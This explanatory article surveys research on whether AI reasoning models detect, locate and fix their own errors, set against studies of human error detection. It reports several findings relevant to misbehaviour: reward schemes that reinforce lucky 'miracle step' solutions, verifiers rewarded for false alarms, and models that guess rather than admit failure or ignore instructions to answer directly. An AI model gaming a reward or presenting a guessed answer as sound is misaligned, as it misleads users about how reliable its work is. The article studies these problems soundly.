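# Simulated and human reasoning: can AI models catch their own errors and change a failing approach?

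## What is a simulated reasoning model, and what counts as catching an error?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known one, in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. A long solution can still go wrong at any line, so it matters whether the model notices the error and what it does next.

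Some journalists call these systems simulated reasoning models. The phrase comes from Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica, who used it in a 2025 report on how well such models wrote olympiad proofs. Edwards meant that the models need not reason as people do, not that they do no reasoning at all. Researchers still argue over whether "reasoning" is the right word, but one can define and test error-catching without settling that.

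### From tokens to a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product, which Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, write out in general form:

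p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

This loop never deletes text, so a wrong number stays in the context and the model conditions every later token on it. When a model "goes back", it adds something like "wait, that can't be right" and continues from there.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. In 2022 researchers found that ordinary language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. Reasoning models work step by step without being asked. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that their chain of thought is plain text written into a scratchpad, with special markers between it and the final answer, and is less exotic than the industry makes it sound. The large American companies keep the raw text private, so outside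 researchers often see only the answer and perhaps a summary.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check of the result, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or the output passes a test. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea, under that name, to two 2024 papers, *DeepSeekMath* and *Tulu 3*.

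The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A maths answer has to appear in a set place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known answer. Code has to pass prepared tests. A further reward, of equal weight, covers layout only. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts, including their working, more probable and the wrong ones less so. DeepSeek did not constrain what the working contained, but passages of checking,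 reflection and trying another method still appeared in it.

### Five abilities and one planted slip

"Catching an error" covers several abilities. Samanta and colleagues split self-correction into verification, localisation and correction. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, makes nearly the same division, using "detection" for the judgement that something is wrong. Changing the approach and abstaining also belong on the list, because some failing attempts contain no faulty line to repair and some problems are beyond the model's ability. A model's written output shows whether it does each of these five things.

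Take a small word problem. A café buys 108 eggs in 14 boxes. Small boxes hold 6 eggs and large boxes hold 10. How many of the boxes are large? Here is a solution with a slip planted in it:

1. If all 14 boxes were small, they would hold 14 × 6 = 74 eggs.
2. The café has 108 − 74 = 34 eggs more than that.
3. Each large box holds 4 more eggs than a small one.
4. So there are 34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 large boxes, or 9 after rounding up.

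Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Two good clues here are that nobody buys half a box and that 9 large boxes and 5 small ones would hold 120 eggs. To detect the error, a model only has to call the solution incorrect. It fails if it approves this solution or rejects a correct one. The second kind of failure is easy to overlook when a test contains only wrong solutions.

Localisation means finding the faulty step, which here is line 1, since 14 × 6 is 84. Line 4 is easy to blame because the trouble becomes visible there. Rounding up was wrong, but 34 ÷ 4 could not have given a whole number. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) base their whole account on the difference between the step that introduces an error and the later step that exposes it. Samanta and colleagues likewise count a localisation as successful only if it identifies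 the first bad step.

Correction means replacing the faulty step with a right one and carrying the change through the later steps. Here, 74 becomes 84, 34 becomes 24, and the answer becomes 24 ÷ 4 = 6 large boxes. Six large boxes and eight small ones hold 60 + 48 = 108 eggs. A half-done correction changes 74 to 84 but leaves the 34 in line 2, or replaces 9 with 8 because 8 is the other whole number next to 8.5.

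Li's results suggest that a model that is better at recognising its own errors isn't necessarily better at repairing them. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school word problems, then questioned each model about its own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong and repaired 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% and repaired 29%. A model can repair an error it hasn't recognised because, when asked to check and correct its work, it may simply solve the problem again and get the right answer. The detection figures need some care because the test included only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

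Suppose the solver had instead started by assuming that the café bought equal numbers of small and large boxes. Seven of each hold 42 + 70 = 112 eggs, four too many. The arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it will not help. Changing the approach means dropping the assumption, returning to the start (backtracking) and trying something else, such as the all-small count above. A solver that fails to do this might recompute 7 × 6 several times, or adjust a number until the total comes to 108. A solver can also make the opposite mistake and abandon the all-small method, which is sound, because a slip in carrying it out produced 8.5.

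The equal-split attempt is also hard to check line by line. "Seven of each" contradicts nothing before it, and only the later total reveals the mistake. Wang and colleagues treat such steps formally, asking whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step can support the next one. They prove that a checker using only the earlier text cannot always tell where the error first becomes detectable.

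Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that no solution was found. A solver who is stuck at 8.5 should report that. Writing "9" instead would be a failure, and a serious one if the reader can't check it. Abstaining with a sound derivation of 6 already on the page would also be a failure, though a milder one. If the café's total were 107, the correct arithmetic would give 23 ÷ 4 = 5.75, and no mixture of boxes could hold 107 eggs because both box sizes are even. "There is no solution" would then be a full answer with a proof behind it, while "I found no solution" describes only the result of the search.

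### Where the information comes from, and when

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to improve its own answer with no outside information about whether it was right. If someone asks the model to review its egg solution and it works out that 9 × 10 + 5 × 6 is 120, that is intrinsic because the model used only information already in the question. External feedback adds new information from a person, another model or a tool, such as a calculator that returns 84 or someone with the answer key who says only that the answer is wrong.

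Using the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising can greatly raise its score. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where it scored 75.8% at the first attempt. When they used the key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right, the score rose to 89.7%. Without the key, one round of self-review lowered it to 38.1%. The key only kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones; it gave no explanation of the questions. These figures come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but experiments that use the answer key this way can still mislead. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes such set-ups as unrealistic, since a real user does not have the answer key.

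Feedback also differs in how much of the error-correction it does for the model. Telling a model that its answer is wrong takes care of detection, and telling it that line 1 is wrong takes care of localisation too. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) supplied the location, and models that had been poor at finding mistakes could then often repair them. Samanta and colleagues think this "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the skill needed to solve the problem in the first place. That seems right, and it makes localisation more interesting to measure than repair. In Samanta and colleagues' main experiment, the model learns only that its answer is wrong and must find the first bad step itself. Software around the model then deletes the text from that step onward, which the model cannot do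 alone, and has the model continue from the last good step.

Kamoi and colleagues also distinguish correction while the model is still generating its reasoning from correction after the response is complete. In the egg problem, a model might write 74, get 8.5, recompute, and answer 6, and a reader who sees only the answer wouldn't know it had made a mistake. Or it might answer 9, and the error would be found, if at all, only when someone asked for a review. The two cases test different things, because a request for review is itself a hint that something may be wrong, and the model gets no such hint while it is still reasoning. Also, the errors left in a reasoning model's finished answer are the ones that any checking in its chain of thought missed.

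### What a reward for the final answer misses

One of the four correct attempts among the 16 could read as follows: 14 × 6 = 74, then 108 − 74 = 24, then 24 ÷ 4 = 6. It contains two slips, each off by ten, that cancel out. The program checks the boxed answer, 6, so the attempt receives the same +1.73 as a flawless solution. Training then makes this whole text, including the slips, a little more likely. A sound solution that ends in "half a dozen" might receive no reward, because the program compares extracted answers, a method that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "simple but brittle".

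Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found such lucky solutions in a small model trained on final answers alone, and sorted its right answers with bad arguments into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another is an error that doesn't affect the answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. The others are generalising from a few cases, assuming something unproved that happens to hold, ignoring a condition such as x ≠ 0, and the "miracle step", a jump to the right result with no derivation. In the egg problem, a miracle step would be getting 8.5 and then writing "so 6 boxes are large".

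Larger models also reached right answers through flawed arguments. The researchers picked 32 questions for which all of the small model's right answers rested on bad arguments. On these questions, they found flawed arguments behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of how the questions were picked, these counts show that leading models of 2025 had the same fault, but not how common it was.

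The obvious remedy is to score each step. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the tradeoff between this approach, called a process reward, and rewarding only the outcome. An outcome reward is reliable when the check is reliable, but it doesn't directly show which steps helped. A process reward judges each step, but it usually comes from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit. DeepSeek kept learned judges out of its reasoning training because of this risk of exploitation.

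An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, can reinforce bad error-checking. *MarsRL* (2025) describes this problem in a team of three models, a solver, a verifier and a corrector. Suppose the solver's answer is right, the verifier reports errors that aren't there, and the corrector still gives the right answer. If all three are rewarded for the final result, the verifier is rewarded for a false alarm. An outcome reward also doesn't require the answer to depend on the written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of task, and on 19 of them its answers came to depend less on its chain of thought.

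When only the final answer is checked, "I found no solution" scores zero, the same as a wrong guess. Since guesses are sometimes right, abstaining scores worse on average than guessing. The problem is worse for proofs, which may have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs. The proof's quality carries 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment carries 0.24, so a worthless proof with an accurate account of its faults can score 0.24, while the same proof presented as correct scores zero.

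## How much does working step by step improve a model's answers, and why?

Working step by step makes a model much more accurate on maths and logic, but helps much less on questions that mostly require recalling a fact. Written steps let the model carry out longer calculations, repeated attempts give it more chances to be right, and a long chain of thought gives it room to check its work. Only checking catches errors, but a test score doesn't show which of these produced a gain.

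### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without any change to the model, its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 18% to 57%. Later that year, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, also at Google, had PaLM write 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 74%.

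Both methods use more inference-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than train the model. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that, on competition maths problems their small model sometimes solved, extra attempts and revisions let it beat a model 14 times its size that used the same total computation. On the hardest problems the extra work helped little, and the larger model did better with the same computation.

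On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one model's score on the same exam from 15.6% to over 70%, while the model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

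These AIME scores are probably somewhat inflated. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data of leading models. They test models on newly held competitions, and they left ordinary models off their list because reasoning models consistently beat them. So reasoning models' advantage doesn't come only from memorised answers. But o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training, so the jump from 12% to 74% doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking.

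### What more effort buys in 2026

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, so one can compare a model with itself. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with five effort levels besides an option to turn reasoning off. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for all five on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge:

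| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens, whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Raising the setting from low to max adds 14 points, but takes about five times the tokens and six times as long, and raises the cost per task from $1.42 to $6.24. Most of the gain comes from the step from low to medium, which adds nine points for less than twice the tokens. The last step adds two points and doubles the time. Some of the tests have the model run commands and read the results, so part of the gain may come from more tool use rather than longer thinking.

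Returns on spending more per task had already diminished steeply in late 2024, when OpenAI previewed its o3 model on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Waiting for the next model can be cheaper. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra by November 2026 at about 15% of the cost per task.

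Token counts are also a poor guide when comparing different models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on an earlier version of the index, although Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000.

More reasoning sometimes raises a model's score while lowering the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses (the software that feeds the game to the model and passes its moves back). In the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, it scored 17.5% at low effort for about $38,000 and 62.7% at max effort for about $26,000. Max effort was probably cheaper because a player who plans for longer wastes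 fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model. Oddly, the model scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort.

The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between calls and compresses long histories. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning off. On these games, the information the model could carry between moves affected its score more than how much it reasoned about each move. For this reason, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a score describes the whole system (model, prompt, harness, stopping rule and budget) and that "more compute" is too vague a description of what someone tested.

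### Written steps as extra computation

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Within each layer, the work happens in parallel. So if a question needs a longer sequence of dependent operations than the layers can carry out, the model can't work out the answer in a single pass, however many parameters it has. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue from that result in the next pass. A network with L layers that writes T tokens can run up to about L × T layers in sequence.

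Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists 1,000 rearrangements of the cups. The ball's final position depends on every rearrangement in order. A model that must answer immediately has to work through the whole list in one pass, but if it can write down the ball's position after each rearrangement, the task becomes 1,000 easy steps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They compared what a transformer can compute as the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input:

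- With no written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. Most complexity theorists believe that following the cups, for lists of any length, lies outside this class.
- With a number of steps proportional to log n, it gains only a little.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. That is enough for the cups.
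- With a number of steps that grows as some power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

These are theorems about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, under assumptions about numerical precision and network design. They don't show that training finds such a setting, or that the calculation depends on the meaning of the written words. Some experiments found gains even from meaningless filler tokens.

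Each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake. If a model updates the ball's position correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing all 1,000 updates without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that answers in one pass avoids these errors, but it is unlikely to solve the problem. Catching errors matters most in the long calculations that a chain of thought makes possible.

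### More attempts, and what a vote cannot reveal

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 40%, five attempts give a 92% chance of at least one right answer. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling of attempts added about the same amount.

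A right answer among five is of little use until someone picks it out. A verifier, meaning a program or model that judges solutions, can do the picking if there is a reliable one. Voting needs no judge. In Hariri and colleagues' notation, the share of votes for an answer a among N attempts that gave valid answers is

q(a) = (number of attempts ending in a) / N

and the method returns the a with the largest share. It ignores the working and compares only final answers, so it suits an exam like the AIME and can't be applied directly to proofs.

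Take a question with two possible answers and five independent attempts. The majority is right when three, four or five attempts are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent attempts is right 60% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, those chances are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only 32% of the time. With 25 attempts, the majority is right about 85% of the time in the first case and about 15% in the second.

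So voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its average score is 50% with or without voting. Voting raised the scores of PaLM and o1 because the right answer was the most common one on most of the questions where their attempts disagreed. When there are many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if the model gives it less than half the time. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over a dozen different numbers, the right answer will usually win.

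When attempts share an error, they tend to give the same wrong answer. Suppose something in the wording of the egg problem leads most attempts to round 8.5 up to 9. The vote then returns 9, and more attempts only make that answer look more certain. In the two-answer case with p at 40%, all five attempts agree on the wrong answer 7.8% of the time and on the right one 1.0% of the time, so a unanimous vote is wrong almost nine times out of ten. The vote count alone can't distinguish this case from a question the model nearly always gets right. To find the error, someone has to check the working or test the answer against the question.

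### Room for checking

Voting compares a model's attempts only after they are complete. Hariri and colleagues point out that within a single chain of thought, the model has no other attempt to fall back on and can only revise its own work. A longer chain gives it more room to revise.

*s1* (2025) tested whether longer reasoning improves a model's answers, using a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop thinking, software suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. With about 7,300 thinking tokens, the model scored 57% on the 2024 AIME. The gains from the methods tested eventually flattened out, or the model ran out of context.

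*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which models lengthened their reasoning mainly by revising their own work, and the number of "Wait" tokens rose in proportion to the length. But a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) counts how often R1-32B, an open model of the DeepSeek-R1 family, changed answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. With a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens, the model scored 41.4% and made 28 harmful changes for every 100 helpful ones. The score was still rising slightly after harmful changes had become more common than helpful ones. It peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens, when there were 118 harmful changes per 100 helpful ones. With 16,000 tokens, the score fell to 53.1% and the harmful changes rose to 284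 per 100. That drop in score is only about five of the test's 198 questions, so the shift in the balance of changes is more telling. The model kept revising after it had mostly run out of errors it could fix.

### Where extra steps help little or hurt

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by about 12 to 14 points on maths and symbolic problems, but by less than one point on average outside maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, nearly all of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer. This fits the explanation that written steps help by providing extra computation, since recalling a fact doesn't take a long sequence of operations that each depend on the last. Most of these results came from prompting ordinary models,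 before reasoning models became common.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the simplest task, they mention two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, insert up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are (the answer is always 2).

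Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less thinking, using a token budget and phrases such as "think harder". In the other, they didn't request a length, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. In both set-ups, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only when no length was requested.

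That difference matters because when a model chooses its own length, a long answer may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause, since a confused model keeps writing. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Thinking Long, but Short* that shorter answers are more accurate on average. Confusion could also explain DeepSeek-R1's collapse. Claude Opus 4 got worse even when the researchers set the budget, so the extra thinking itself probably did harm.

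The chains of thought give some idea of how this happens. Models picked up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and answered incorrectly. In another version, the researchers worded trivial questions like famous puzzles. One resembles the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question is only how many rooms there are. Although they had plenty of room to check, models remarked on the resemblance and then applied the famous puzzle's elaborate solution. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

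In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. Without the examples, it had been elaborating a guess with no known grades to test it against.

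On logic-grid puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on whether the researchers or the models set the length. When Gema and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. When the models chose the length, the longest attempts by Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate than the shortest, and the long ones often contained repeated second-guessing of sound deductions. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The study shows that inverse scaling, in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, does occur, but because its tasks were designed to bring out such failures, it can't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

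Work from 2026 suggests that wasted thinking is far more common than harmful thinking, a distinction that *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) draws explicitly. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models on four groups of benchmarks, asking for an answer at successive points in each chain of thought to see when accuracy stopped rising. The models averaged 8,281 thinking tokens, and about 64% of the thinking came after the point of highest measured accuracy. Most of those later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among the rest, harmful ones became relatively more common. The models with the most surplus thinking didn't necessarily lose the most accuracy.

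Models are also bad at limiting their reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases in which models ignored an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and kept reasoning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces different, relevant approaches and there is a reliable way to judge between them. Length alone is not the source of improvement, and without these conditions extra computation may only amplify a mistake.

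The token-by-token measurements from 2026 come from open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models. GPT-6 Astra's index score didn't fall with any increase in effort from low to max, which suggests that harmful overthinking isn't a dominant problem for the strongest models. But the score is an average over many tests, so the extra thinking could still have made answers worse on particular tasks.

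## How well do people notice their own errors and abandon failing approaches?

People catch many of their calculation errors, but they are worse at noticing errors in their method, and they often stay with a first approach that isn't working. Experts are better at noticing errors and at changing approach. Much of the evidence comes from small studies in which people talked aloud as they worked, so the percentages are rough.

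### Catching slips and missing wrong methods

In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked ten people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems, and told another ten to check each step in various ways after completing it. The solvers made 56 errors and noticed 25 of them (45%) as they worked. About half of the errors they noticed were computational. The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, so at least 22 of the 56 remained.

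The most common clue that something was wrong in the think-aloud records was an extreme value, such as a standard deviation larger than the whole range of the data, which can't be right. This clue is missing when an error leads to a plausible number.

*Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (Allwood, 1984) examined how people notice their errors. Some made a routine check without suspecting anything, some suddenly saw a particular mistake, and some had only a vague sense that the result was odd. People who were suspicious of their results checked more strictly and found more errors. Participants caught slips in carrying out a method more often than mistakes in choosing one. This may be because someone who has misunderstood the method will probably check the work with the same misunderstanding.

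A person can also react to an error without being able to report it. In 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while software secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors they hadn't made. The typists tended to say that the inserted errors were their own and that they had typed the corrected words correctly. But their typing slowed after real errors and not after inserted ones.

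People are also easier on their own arguments than on other people's. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't spot the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their answer had been wrong. So people can often find a flaw they had overlooked in their own argument when they think it is someone else's, and studies of how well people review others' work probably overstate how well they catch their own errors.

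### Staying with the first idea

*Learning to think mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) describes more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar maths problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction and kept to it whatever happened, so the attempt failed if their first choice was wrong.

Schoenfeld compared attempts by dividing each into episodes of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan and verifying. A typical failed attempt was a little reading, then about twenty minutes of exploring. A mathematician who hadn't worked on geometry for years spent more than half the time on a geometry problem just trying to understand it, and commented often on how the attempt was going. On SERC, an education website at Carleton College, Schoenfeld writes that a mathematician came up with "enough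 potential wild goose chases to keep an army of problem solvers busy", but quickly dropped the ones that led nowhere. Unlike most of the students, the mathematician solved the problem.

Students can learn to get somewhat better at noticing their errors and abandoning failing approaches. In Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, students had to be ready at any moment to explain what they were doing, why, and how the result would help. By the end, they followed a single unexamined idea in far fewer of their attempts. The course also taught other problem-solving techniques, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses Schoenfeld's scheme for dividing problem solving into episodes to analyze the chains of thought of AI models.

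Experience can make it harder to change approach. In what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set, a familiar method comes to mind and blocks a better one. Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, one can get 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people several problems that this method solves, then one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the longer method used it again, while people without the practice nearly always found the short solution.

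Another problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives the right answer. Many of the practised people failed to solve this problem, while nearly everyone without the practice solved it. This problem is closer to the situation of a model with a failing approach, because the recipe visibly produces the wrong amount. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

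Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect in chess experts in 2008. They showed players a position with a familiar five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest. Players who found the familiar mate said they were looking for a quicker one, but a camera showed that their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the mate they had already found. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the short one. In a related study, a familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, though the strongest players were the least affected.

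People's reports that they are looking for alternatives are therefore weak evidence that they are doing so. The chess players seem to have been sincere, but they didn't know where their attention was going.

### How reliably mathematicians judge proofs

Judging someone else's proof is a purer test of error detection, since the reader doesn't have to produce anything. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read six short arguments. Three arguments contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was open to dispute.

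| Argument | Clear mistake? | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | No | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | No | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | No | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Yes | 0 | 8 |

The mathematicians made 36 judgements of the clearly flawed arguments and got all of them right. The undergraduates accepted those arguments 28 times out of 54, about as often as if they had flipped coins. Argument 4 is supposed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Its second line is n = 3m, which is already the conclusion, but 11 of the 18 students accepted the argument.

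Argument 3 tries to prove the same theorem. It goes from n² = 3x to nn = 3x, and then concludes that 3 divides n. The conclusion is true because 3 is prime, but the argument omits this reason. Some mathematicians will fill in a step like that, and others want it written down.

The students and mathematicians took about the same time overall. Students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that they were working out the unstated reasons connecting one line to the next. Some mathematicians interviewed by Weber (2008) said they first skim a proof to get the overall picture. Inglis and Alcock checked this claim and found that, on average, the mathematicians in their eye-tracking study first looked at the last line only halfway through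 their reading time, which doesn't look like skimming. The proofs were short, so mathematicians may still skim longer ones.

Students sometimes reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Weber describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics majors judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical objection, so counting correct verdicts would have overstated the group's ability to find errors. In another study that Weber describes, eight undergraduates initially judged proofs at chance level but improved when an interviewer's questions made them reflect, which helped them apply knowledge they already had.

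When mathematicians disagree about a proof, either some of them have missed a flaw or they have different standards. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who had accepted it then read an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most didn't change their minds. If they had overlooked the problem, many more would probably have switched, so different standards are the likelier explanation.

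Mathematicians disagree less about typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Expert judgment is therefore a good standard for clear errors in short proofs but a poor one for gaps that a reader could fill. None of these studies shows how often experts miss an error in a long research paper.

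### Confidence

In the calculus study, the mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a flaw, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one.

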